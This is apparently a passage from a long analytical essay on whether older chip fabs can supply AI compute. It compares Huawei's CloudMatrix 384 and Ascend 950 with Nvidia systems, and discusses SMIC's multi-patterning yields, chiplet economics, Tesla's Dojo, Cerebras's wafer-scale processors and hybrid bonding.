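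Nvidia considered a similar design in 2022, a 256-GPU system called Ranger, but dropped it because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei saves some of the power by using transceivers without the signal-processing chip that usually cleans up the data. If each transceiver draws 5 to 10 W, a typical range for modules of this speed, it uses 12 to 25 picojoules per bit, and all 6,912 together draw 35 to 70 kW. That is 6–12% of the 559 kW usually quoted for the whole system, so the optics account for only a small part of its high power use, less than the additional switches do.

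Huawei spends the money and power to avoid the slow links between racks that Patel raised as an objection to older chips. Its fast network covers all 16 racks. An Ascend package can send about 0.4 terabytes a second to the others, less than half of Blackwell's 0.9, but it does less than a third of the arithmetic. The CloudMatrix therefore has about 40% more bandwidth per unit of computing than the Nvidia rack.

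### Compute and power against Nvidia's rack

The table compares the two systems in BF16, a 16-bit number format that chips process at the same speed as FP16. One PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The rows for dies, wafers and energy follow from the totals and die areas of 665 mm² for Ascend and about 850 mm² for Blackwell.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 768 | 144 |
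| Total compute (BF16) | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s |
| Compute per die | 0.39 PFLOP/s | 1.25 PFLOP/s |
| Compute per wafer, before yield | 31 PFLOP/s | 75 PFLOP/s |
| System power | about 559 kW | about 145 kW |
| Energy per operation, whole system | 1.9 pJ | 0.8 pJ |

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 gets 1.7 times the compute of Nvidia's rack by using more than five times as many dies. Each Blackwell die does 3.2 times as much arithmetic as an Ascend die, partly because it is bigger. A wafer fits about 80 Ascend dies but only 60 Blackwell dies, which narrows the gap per wafer to a factor of 2.4. Peak transistor density rises by a factor of 1.9 from 7 nm to the 5 nm family that Blackwell uses, so the older process explains most of the per-wafer gap and design explains the rest.

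Based on the power totals, the CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's rack. Patel and colleagues give slightly higher ratios of 4.1 for power and 2.5 for energy per operation. The same circuit draws about 1.4 times as much power on 7 nm as on 5 nm. Dividing 2.3 by 1.4 leaves a factor of 1.6 for chip design, older memory and the larger network. The gap is smaller for work limited mainly by memory bandwidth. The CloudMatrix has 3.6 times the memory capacity of Nvidia's rack and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, and it uses 1.9 times as much power per unit of bandwidth.

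### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Peak figures don't measure how long the chips sit idle. The best published evidence on idle time comes from Zuo and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 packages. The model has 671 billion parameters, divided mostly among 256 sub-networks called experts, and it sends each token to eight of them. When the model is spread over many dies, they have to exchange data for every token, which creates heavy traffic.

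Serving a model has two stages. In prefill, the system reads the user's prompt, and in decode it writes the answer one token at a time. Zuo and colleagues gave 96 packages to prefill and 160 to decode, so each of the 320 decode dies held a single expert or a copy of one. They converted most of the arithmetic to 8-bit integers (INT8), and on 16 benchmarks the model scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service. The table gives output per processor in tokens a second. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links.

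| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026–7,839 |
| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850–2,325 |

In both stages, an Ascend package needed two 7 nm dies to reach about 90% of the speed of an H100, which has one 5 nm die. The higher prefill speed in the abstract, 6,688 tokens a second, is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the experts.

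Huawei and SiliconFlow ran the Ascend tests themselves, on Huawei's own cloud, and took the Nvidia figures from others' published results. The test conditions also differ: the Nvidia decode tests mostly used larger batches, which raise output, and the H100 result simulates one of the software techniques. Zuo and colleagues prefer to divide output by peak compute, which puts the Ascend ahead, at 1.29 decode tokens a second per TFLOP/s against 1.10 for the H100. That ratio doesn't show which chip is better to own, but it is the relevant one for judging idle time. If the ratio is right, the 7 nm dies spent no more of their time waiting for data than Nvidia's did.

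Performance in ordinary use may be lower. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Ascend's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and training depends on software more than serving a finished model does.

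The comparison is also with Hopper, while Patel's 20-fold gap was between Hopper and Blackwell at 100 tokens a second per user. The main decode result allows 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens a second per user. When Zuo and colleagues cut the limit to 15 milliseconds, about 67 tokens a second per user, output per package fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second. The CloudMatrix therefore does well when users can wait, but probably falls much further behind Blackwell when they want quick answers.

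### Who made the dies

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, but most of the dies in the 910C came from TSMC. Patel and colleagues report that the US government, the teardown firm TechInsights and others examined 910B and 910C chips and found TSMC dies in every one. Huawei got the dies by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. The wafers provided 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C.

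Those numbers are roughly consistent. At about $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, enough for 4 million dies. If 2.9 million worked, the yield was a little over 70%, which is plausible for a process that TSMC had been running for years.

The CloudMatrix is therefore good evidence about TSMC's 7 nm lines, the kind of older factory Dwarkesh had in mind, but poor evidence that China can build such a system alone. The memory was also foreign. Patel and colleagues say Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, mainly from Samsung, before the United States banned their export. To replace the TSMC dies, Huawei depends on SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has to work without EUV.

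### Multi-patterning

A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. Engineers call this distance, from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, the pitch. The finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need a pitch of 30 to 40 nm. The usual way to halve the pitch is self-aligned double patterning:

1. The fab prints a set of temporary lines 80 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin, even film that covers the tops and sides.
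3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides, as two thin walls along each line.
4. It removes the temporary lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is 40 nm.
5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer underneath.

In quadruple patterning, the fab repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls as the new temporary lines. This divides the original pitch by four, so a 128 nm pitch becomes 32 nm.

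The walls are continuous, so the fab has to cut them into separate wires with further exposures. Each cut needs its own mask, which the machine must align with the pattern already on the wafer. Any misalignment is called overlay error, and a cut that lands a few nanometres off can sever a neighbouring wire or leave two wires joined. An alternative method prints every second line in a separate exposure, so an overlay error moves half the lines towards their neighbours. EUV can print many of these layers in one exposure, with one mask that only has to align with the layer below.

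Every additional coating, etch and exposure takes machine time and gives defects another chance to appear. If each extra step spoiled 0.5% of the dies, 30 extra steps would spoil 14%. Large dies suffer most. In the simplest model, defects fall at random, with an average density *D* per unit area, and a die of area *A* works only if none lands on it:

yield = *e*^(−*D* × *A*)

Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip from SMIC. At the same defect density, the yield would be 12% for an 800 mm² die and 18% for a die the size of the 910C's. The 18% figure is about a quarter of the yield that TSMC's dies appear to have had.

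### What SMIC has reached

SMIC began shipping 7 nm chips in 2022. The third version of the process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from a teardown. SemiAnalysis also cut the chip open, and *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares it with a chip made on TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that, unlike N+3, uses EUV.

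They put N+3 at 113 million transistors per mm² and N6 at 108 million. N+3's lowest wiring layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with about 40 nm on N6, which required SMIC to use quadruple patterning. The lines on that layer vary in width from 21.5 to 24 nm, a typical side effect of quadruple patterning. SMIC also increased density by packing transistors more tightly, for example by placing electrical contacts directly over the active part of the transistor.

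N+3's density did not bring comparable speed or efficiency. Apple's low-power phone core is 20% faster on integer work than the main core of Huawei's Kirin 9030, and it draws 1 W rather than 4.5 W. Much of that difference comes from Apple's newer TSMC process and its core design, so the comparison overstates the weakness of N+3 itself.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per mm² without EUV, similar to TSMC's 5 nm, but only by extending quadruple patterning to more layers. Each change is plausible alone, but together they would make N+4 a harder step than N+3 was. SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions, so SMIC's output may soon be only part of China's supply.

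SMIC publishes no yield figures, and outside analysts disagree about the large dies. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights judged in March that N+3 was not viable for data-centre AI chips because too few of them would work. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than a million N+3 processors in 2026.

### The Ascend 950

Huawei redesigned the chip to suit the process. The Ascend 950, its 2026 flagship, has two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of 665 mm². At the defect density from the phone-chip example, this raises the yield from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer produces about 50 good dies instead of 14, and more than twice the area of working silicon.

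The drawback is that each package computes less. The 950 performs 1 PFLOP/s in FP8, about half as much as an H100 from 2022, whereas the 910C performs about 1.5 PFLOP/s in 8-bit integers. But the 950 can also use 4-bit numbers, at 2 PFLOP/s. Huawei says that each generation will roughly double the computing power of the last. Epoch AI expects the chips up to the 970, due in 2028, to stay on N+3 and N+4, which would add only about 20% to density, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in a package. Huawei does not plan to stack two layers of logic in its Ascend chips until 2030.

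Huawei makes two versions of the 950 because HBM is even scarcer in China than elsewhere. The 950PR, intended for prefill, has 128 gigabytes of what appears to be ordinary low-power memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT has faster memory, at 4 terabytes a second, for decode, which reads the model's weights repeatedly. The 950PR is one of the first AI processors in volume production to avoid HBM because of the shortage, though it works well only for prefill.

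Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The total is made up of 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. Adjusted for speed, they equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Epoch AI's mix would need 3 million, so either one of the figures is well off or Huawei expanded its plans.

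SMIC's yields probably don't set this limit. The 1.07 million processors in the 950 series contain 2.14 million dies, which would take about 43,000 wafers at 50 good dies a wafer. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have nearly 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2025, so making a year's supply of these dies would take less than one month of that capacity. At a 10% yield, it would still take only about three months. Phone chips compete for the same lines, and some of that capacity cannot run N+3, but the remaining margin is large.

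Memory supply is much tighter. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, and estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Like a Western company that reopened 7 nm lines in 2026, Huawei would then have plenty of logic dies but too little memory to go with them. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese memory production would be enough for 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia makes in 2026.

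### Larger clusters and delayed exports

Huawei's next clusters are far larger than the CloudMatrix. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960, due in late 2027, connects 15,488. Each chip in the Atlas 960 can send about 1.1 terabytes a second, but Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot build a network of that size in which every chip talks to every other at full speed. In the Atlas 950, Huawei links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods through a further layer of switches, and distant chips share the upper links. Bandwidth therefore falls with distance, which the CloudMatrix had avoided, though the drops occur between larger groups of chips than in earlier designs. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between one half of the system and the other, which would show how severe these drops are.

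Huawei's schedule has moved both ways. The company brought the Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report from September 2026. It also plans to ship optical modules that sit close to the processor, which shortens the electrical path and speeds up the link. But Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани*, a weaker source, reports that the 950DT clusters for training are still in tests, with large deliveries only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It also credits DeepSeek with a measured decode speed of 138 tokens a second for a single user on the 950DT. If that holds up, it partly answers the objection about fast responses, but the cost is hard to judge without knowing how many users were served at once.

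Demand within China absorbs most of what Huawei can make. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Huawei raised the chip's price by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. In September it put off selling the chips widely abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

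Huawei has since begun to sell computing time on its chips instead. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* describes a $150 million cluster in Shantou that processes foreign customers' data in China and sends back the results. Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Neither step adds to the world's supply of compute, since processors serving foreign customers are unavailable to Chinese ones.

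### Does plentiful electricity excuse the inefficiency?

Patel and colleagues argue that the CloudMatrix's power use is "not a limiting factor in China". Since 2011, China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Its AI companies are short of chips, so it makes sense to use more electricity to get more computing from the chips they have.

The cost side of this argument is sound. Nvidia racks with the same compute as one CloudMatrix would draw about 242 kW, which is 317 kW less than Huawei's system. Each year, the extra power costs $220,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the extra data-centre capacity costs about $250,000 at the $800 per kilowatt used earlier for 7 nm chips. Spread over the work of 303 H100s, the total is $0.18 per H100-hour. The shortage premium in 2026 was as much as $1.40 an hour in the West, and Chinese companies cannot freely buy Blackwell at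 any price.

China's grid should also be able to power as many chips as Huawei can make. If all 1.5 million Ascend processors made in 2026 drew as much power as those in the CloudMatrix, about 1.5 kW each, they would need 2.2 GW. China has added well over 1,000 GW of generating capacity in about 14 years, an average of more than 70 GW a year. Solar panels and wind turbines produce far less than their capacity over a year, but the margin is large enough to allow for this.

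The argument weakens as the number of chips grows. Patel put the 2030 ceiling at 200 GW of new Nvidia-class systems a year. The same compute at CloudMatrix efficiency would need about 460 GW a year, which would strain even China's grid. The argument also fails where power is short. An American operator with a fixed gigawatt to fill would get only 43% as much compute from CloudMatrix systems as from GB200 racks.

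## Chiplets and wafer-sized processors

Huawei had to join 384 packages with optical fibre partly because each package held only two 7 nm dies. Engineers can keep more of the traffic on short wires by putting more dies in each package or by leaving a whole wafer uncut. A chiplet is a small die designed to work with others in one package.

Combining dies matters more at older nodes, because lithography machines limit the size of a die and older nodes fit fewer transistors into the same area. Cerebras, an American company that makes wafer-sized processors, fitted 26 million transistors into each square millimetre at 16 nm and 56 million at 7 nm, according to AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*. At those densities, the largest possible die, 858 mm², holds 22 billion transistors at 16 nm and 48 billion at 7 nm. To match the H100's 80 billion transistors, a package would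 need four of the largest 16 nm dies or two of the largest 7 nm ones.

### Yield and cost

Small dies also waste less silicon. The formula applied earlier to SMIC's chips, yield = *e*^(−*D* × *A*), shows how much. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) gives a defect density *D* of about 0.001 per mm² for TSMC's 5 nm process. At that density:

- a die of 800 mm² works *e*^(−0.8) = 45% of the time;
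- a die of 200 mm² works *e*^(−0.2) = 82% of the time.

Four small dies picked at random would all work 45% of the time (0.82⁴), as often as the large die. Chiplets save silicon because they are tested before assembly, so a defect wastes 200 mm² instead of 800. On average the fab must process 1,780 mm² for each working large die, but only 980 mm² for four working chiplets.

Each chiplet also needs circuits to exchange data with its neighbours. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model from Tsinghua University, allows 10% of the chiplet's area for them. That seems about right, since *Occamy* (2025), which describes a working system of two 12 nm chiplets, reports 11%. With a 10% allowance, each chiplet grows to 222 mm². The table compares the silicon needed at three defect densities. The middle one is Feng and Ma's estimate for TSMC's 7 nm process when it was new, and the last is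 the density implied by the yield of SMIC's phone chip.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 800 mm² die | Yield, 222 mm² chiplet | Silicon per good processor, one die | Silicon per good processor, four chiplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45% | 80% | 1,780 mm² | 1,110 mm² |
| 0.13 | 35% | 75% | 2,260 mm² | 1,190 mm² |
| 0.26 | 12% | 56% | 6,420 mm² | 1,590 mm² |

Splitting the die saves three quarters of the silicon at SMIC's defect density but less than 40% at TSMC's. A mature 14 nm or 28 nm line has few defects, so splitting saves less there.

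Two refinements reduce the estimated benefit of chiplets. Defects tend to cluster, so several may land on a die that is already broken. Feng and Ma therefore use yield = (1 + *D* × *A* ÷ *c*)^(−*c*), where a smaller *c* means more clustering. With *c* set at 3, the large die in the middle row yields 41% instead of 35%. More importantly, AI chips contain spare parts. The H100 has 144 identical cores and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so a defect in a core usually disables about 6 mm² and leaves the rest of the die usable. For a processor like that, chiplets save much less silicon than the table suggests, and the size limit is the better reason to use them.

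Packaging costs offset part of the saving. Feng and Ma estimate that better yield cuts the cost of a 14 nm processor by up to 35%, while the links and packaging add more than 25% on an ordinary package and more than 50% on a silicon interposer, the wiring layer that CoWoS uses. They conclude that advanced packaging is cost-effective only with advanced processes. However, their model leaves out performance and power, and it compares each package with a single die of the same total area. A buyer who wants 3,000 mm² of 14 nm silicon acting as one chip doesn't have that alternative, because no ordinary die is that large.

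### Energy and bandwidth across the joint

Moving a bit one millimetre along a wire on a die takes very roughly 0.1 picojoules. Moving it between two dies takes about 0.3 to 0.6 picojoules on a silicon interposer and 0.5 to 2 on an ordinary organic package. A 28 nm link for organic packages, demonstrated in 2013, used 0.54 picojoules per bit, so old transistors are not much of a handicap for these links.

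Nvidia's Blackwell passes about 10 terabytes a second between its two dies. At 0.5 picojoules per bit, that traffic draws 40 W, about 4% of the chip's roughly 1,000 W. At 2 picojoules per bit, it would draw 160 W. Moving a bit 14 mm across a chiplet takes 1.4 picojoules, more than moving it between dies over silicon wiring. Splitting a die therefore adds little to power use, as long as the package uses silicon wiring.

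Bandwidth is the harder problem, because the connections have to fit along the edges of the die. HBM4 moves about 0.2 terabytes a second through each millimetre of edge. At the same density, each of the four chiplets above could exchange about 6 terabytes a second with its two neighbours, while tens or hundreds of terabytes a second move within a die. Patel says even Blackwell loses some performance when data crosses between its two dies, though far less than when it leaves the package.

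Memory connections also take up space along a chiplet's edges. In *Occamy*, one side of each 73 mm² chiplet connects to HBM and another to the second chiplet. These two interfaces take up 36% of the chiplet's area, almost as much as the 39% used for computing. They would take up a smaller share of a larger chiplet, because area grows faster than edge length. Designers can use cheaper organic packages instead, but *Hecaton* (2024), a proposal for training language models on chiplets, notes that these offer relatively low bandwidth.

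### The Big Chip and its 22 nm prototype

The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has proposed using many more chiplets. In December 2023, its researchers described a "Big Chip" architecture and a prototype called Zhejiang. According to The Next Platform (2023), Zhejiang uses a 22 nm process, probably SMIC's, and has 16 chiplets on a silicon interposer. Each chiplet has 16 cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, and all 256 cores share memory. The design can grow to 100 chiplets and 1,600 cores.

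The links between chiplets save wiring by letting several signals take turns on the same connection. This simplifies the interposer, but the signals have to share the connection's bandwidth. Assembly is also difficult with 100 chiplets, because one bad joint can ruin a package full of working dies. If each chiplet bonds correctly 99% of the time, 96% of four-chiplet packages survive assembly, compared with 85% of 16-chiplet packages and 37% of 100-chiplet packages. If each chiplet bonds correctly 99.9% of the time, 90% of 100-chiplet packages survive.

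The researchers want the Big Chip to have more than a trillion transistors in thousands of square millimetres, and they would need a newer node to do it. A trillion transistors in 10,000 mm² means 100 million per mm², which is above the peak density of TSMC's 7 nm process. Cerebras needed almost a whole wafer to hold 1.2 trillion at 16 nm.

The South China Morning Post reports that the team hopes to use the chip for scientific computing and AI training, but neither it nor The Next Platform describes Zhejiang running an AI model. The largest gap is in the memory design. The researchers did not specify how 100 chiplets would reach enough memory, and The Next Platform could only guess whether the chip would use HBM, faster ordinary memory or large amounts of SRAM. The researchers also gave no delivery date. In 2026 Zhejiang still appears to be a research prototype. It is better evidence that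 a 22 nm fab can build a many-chiplet processor than that such a processor is useful for AI.

### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla built its own many-die processor, Dojo, which it presented in 2021 as a machine for training the neural networks in its driving software. Each tile joins 25 dies of 645 mm², made on TSMC's 7 nm process, in a package about the size of a wafer. Tesla reported a peak of 9 PFLOP/s per tile in BF16, at 15 kW, with 11 gigabytes of SRAM.

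Twenty-five of Nvidia's A100s, also 7 nm chips, have a peak of 7.8 PFLOP/s and draw 10 kW. The Dojo tile had 15% more computing power and much faster links between dies, but it used about 30% more energy per operation. The largest difference was in memory, as the 25 A100s had at least 1,000 gigabytes of HBM, about 90 times the tile's SRAM. Patel says Tesla could not put HBM on the package.

Dojo's small memory suited convolutional neural networks, which process images by applying the same small filters repeatedly. Patel calls Dojo "probably the best chip" for them even now, though he cites no benchmark. Transformers, the networks behind language models, read far more data per step, and he says Dojo's shape, memory and arithmetic units suit them poorly. He also says networking, memory bandwidth and cooling become harder as packages grow.

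According to Patel in March 2026, Tesla cancelled Dojo and later restarted it. Dojo is still good evidence that 25 dies made on an older process can work as one processor. But Tesla designed it for one kind of neural network, and the AI field moved to another before the design had proved worthwhile.

### Cerebras's uncut wafer

Cerebras makes its processor from a single piece of silicon instead of joining separate dies. A lithography machine normally prints the same pattern in separate fields across the wafer, leaving narrow blank strips where the saw will cut. Cerebras adds wires across those strips, as AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* reported in 2019, and then cuts out one square of 46,225 mm². The square covers 65% of the wafer, a smaller share than ordinary dies would use.

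Earlier attempts at wafer-sized chips failed partly because every wafer has defects, so a chip that needs all its parts would never work. *100x Defect Tolerance* explains how Cerebras avoids this:

1. It divides the wafer into very small cores, each about 0.05 mm², joined in a grid.
2. It tests the cores and disables the faulty ones.
3. It reroutes the connections through redundant links, so that spare cores nearby take over and software can treat the grid as complete.

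At TSMC's 5 nm defect density, a wafer-sized chip has about 46 defects, which disable 2.2 mm² of cores. Cerebras estimates that a wafer of H100-sized dies made on the same process would lose 361 mm². This comparison overstates Cerebras's advantage, because Cerebras sells its chips with 93% of the cores switched on, close to the H100's 92%. The wafer-sized chip has 70,000 spare cores for 46 expected defects, so the spares probably also have to cover clusters of defects and limits on rerouting.

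The method does not need a new node, and Cerebras's first chip, in 2019, used 16 nm. At SMIC's phone-chip defect density, a wafer-sized processor would have about 120 defects instead of 46, and 70,000 spare cores would still be plenty. Such a design could largely remove the yield problem that limits large Chinese dies, although a defect in the power supply or in wiring without a backup could still ruin the wafer.

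The table compares the company's chips at three nodes, using figures from AnandTech and ServeTheHome. The last row gives the number of wafers needed to hold DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters in SRAM at one byte each.

| | WSE-1 (2019) | WSE-2 (2021) | WSE-3 (2024) | WSE-3 Turbo (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
| Cores | 400,000 | 850,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
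| Transistors | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion | 4 trillion |
| SRAM | 18 GB | 40 GB | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Wafers to hold DeepSeek-R1 | 38 | 17 | 16 | 16 |

Keeping the model in SRAM lets the processor read it very quickly. Cerebras (2026) puts the Turbo's memory bandwidth at 43.2 petabytes a second, equal to about 17,000 stacks of HBM4. The company reports that its newest system, the CS-4, which has three of these wafers, ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B at more than 4,400 tokens a second for one user, up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. This is the vendor's own test, and single-user speed does not show how many users can share the machine, which largely determines the cost.

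The drawback of wafer-sized processors is low compute per wafer. Cerebras quotes 75 PFLOP/s for the WSE-2, but this counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives 7.5 PFLOP/s in FP16 and a maximum system power of 23 kW. The WSE-2 therefore has about a quarter of the compute of a wafer of Huawei's Ascend dies, before yield losses, and uses 3.1 picojoules per operation, compared with 1.9 for the CloudMatrix. Cerebras's cloud now uses AMD's GPUs to process prompts, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). The wafers do the decoding, where their memory bandwidth helps most.

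Memory capacity is the other weakness. Cerebras says its systems can support models of more than 50 trillion parameters, but at one byte each, the weights alone would fill the SRAM of more than 1,100 wafers. The Turbo's external links carry 300 gigabytes a second, about 1/144,000 of its SRAM's bandwidth, so fetching weights from elsewhere during a reply would be very slow. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that logic and memory already fill the wafer, so designers can add SRAM only by removing something else. Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on the wafer two generations from now.

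Power and cooling needed unusual engineering but have not stopped Cerebras from building the chips. The WSE-2 produces about 0.5 W of heat per square millimetre, compared with 0.86 W for an H100, but it draws 20 kW or more through one piece of silicon. *Can Giant Microchips Become a Big Deal?* explains that current fed from the edge of a circuit board would reach some regions too weakly, so Cerebras supplies each region from directly behind. The silicon and the board also expand by different amounts as they warm up. ServeTheHome lists the Turbo's power as unknown, but the Turbo is twice as fast as its predecessor with the same number of transistors, so it probably draws considerably more power.

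Software is a commercial obstacle too. Customers can write models in PyTorch, a common AI framework, but Cerebras's own tools must map the work onto the wafer. Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture* quotes an analyst who expects some companies to need a management system separate from the one for their GPUs.

By late 2026 Cerebras was selling as much as it could supply. Its wafers run the Ultrafast tier of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it lacked the capacity for a broad rollout. It expected $940–960 million of revenue for the year and had contracted 700 MW of data-centre power for delivery by the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026). At the WSE-3's 27 kW per wafer, 700 MW would run at most 26,000 wafers. If TSMC's 7 nm lines make 150,000 wafers a month, as Dwarkesh guessed, that is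 about five days of output, so wafer supply is clearly not limiting Cerebras. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, names data-centre space as a constraint on the whole industry.

### Can 3 nm chips use the same tricks?

Patel objects that chipmakers can put 3 nm dies in the same large packages, and his arithmetic is right. In the same package, the 3 nm version still has up to 3.2 times as many transistors as the older one and uses less energy. Cerebras's own history supports him, since the company said its 5 nm wafer did twice the work of its 7 nm wafer at the same power and price.

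But packaging does reduce the time lost to slow links. If 7 nm chips lose a third of their working time this way, as in the earlier cost example, the 3 nm advantage in useful compute grows from 3.2-fold to 4.8-fold. If larger packages keep most of the traffic on fast wires for both, most of that increase disappears, because a 3 nm system that already fits the job in one package gains little from a bigger one. The remaining gap comes from the transistors.

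The objection is weakest for processors that hold their data in SRAM. When Cerebras moved its wafer from 7 nm to 5 nm, the transistor count rose 54%, but SRAM rose only 10% and memory bandwidth about 5%. Cerebras had moved to a new node with each generation until 2026, when it did not. gentic.news, a weak source that cites SemiAnalysis, attributes this to the lack of any gain in SRAM density at 3 nm. Patel and Ahmad likewise reported identical SRAM cell sizes for 5 nm and N3E. If a model is too large for a few wafers, a 7 nm wafer can hold 91% as much of it as a 5 nm wafer, while a 16 nm wafer can hold only 41% as much.

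Chiplets also let older fabs supplement leading-edge ones. AMD's server processors combine 7 nm computing dies with a 12 nm die that handles memory and other connections. SK Hynix uses TSMC's 12 nm process for the bottom die of its HBM4 stacks, according to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026). If a designer moved a quarter of an 800 mm² 3 nm die to an older node, and links took up 10% of the new 3 nm die, that die would measure 667 mm² and each 3 nm wafer would supply 20% more processors. In Patel's calculation for 2030, this would raise the ceiling from 200 GW a year to only about 220 GW, because memory and 5 nm logic would still need the same EUV time.

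### How fast packaging can expand

All of this requires packaging capacity, which was scarce in early 2025. That scarcity strengthens Patel's objection. An Ascend die does less than a third as much arithmetic as a Blackwell die, so limited packaging capacity is better used for Blackwell. A reopened 7 nm fab would need its own packaging lines.

Those packaging lines can grow faster than leading-edge fabs, mainly because an interposer needs only coarse wiring. *Occamy* used one that GlobalFoundries made on a 65 nm process with four metal layers, and many old fabs could produce something similar. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, while Patel expects the world's stock of EUV machines to grow two and a half times in about four years. Bonding machines, testing and skilled staff can still run short, and a large interposer has its own yield problems.

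Manufacturers are also developing panel-level packaging, which assembles chips on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. A 510 by 515 mm panel has 3.7 times the area of a 300 mm wafer and wastes less at the edges, so each pass through the line could produce several times as many packages. However, large panels warp when heated, and machines built for round wafers cannot handle them. Panel lines will therefore probably add little capacity in the next year or two, but they could add a great deal by the end of the decade.

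Production of ordinary organic packages is the quickest to expand, because the industry already makes them in huge numbers for phones, PCs and servers. They are also cheaper at 14 nm, according to Feng and Ma's figures. But they cannot carry the thousands of connections that HBM needs, so they suit chips that keep their data in SRAM or use ordinary DRAM.

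## Stacked silicon: Huawei's LogicFolding and the 14 nm logic with 18 nm memory proposal

Dies stacked face to face can exchange data across their whole surface, while dies placed side by side can do so only along their edges, where space for connections is limited. Two Chinese proposals use this to make up for older nodes. Huawei divides the circuits of a phone processor between two stacked dies, and Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, wants to bond memory directly to 14 nm logic.

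### Hybrid bonding

Both proposals depend on hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon without solder:

1. The fab covers each wafer with insulating oxide, sets copper pads into it and polishes the surface almost perfectly flat.
2. It turns one wafer over and lines up the pads on the two wafers.
3. It presses the wafers together, and the oxide surfaces stick.
4. It heats the pair. Copper expands more than oxide, so the facing pads meet and fuse.

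Copper pads can sit much closer together than solder bumps, which must be tens of micrometres apart or they run together when they melt. At a pitch of *p* micrometres, a square millimetre holds 1,000,000 ÷ *p*² pads. AMD bonds extra cache memory to its processors at a pitch of 9 micrometres, which allows about 12,000 pads per mm². Huawei reports a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, which allows about 440,000.

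AMD's link carries 2.5 terabytes a second at 0.05 picojoules per bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*. Side-by-side dies on a silicon interposer use 0.3 to 0.6 picojoules per bit.

Shorter wires save energy because a chip has to charge a wire to send a signal along it:

energy per signal ≈ *C* × *V*²

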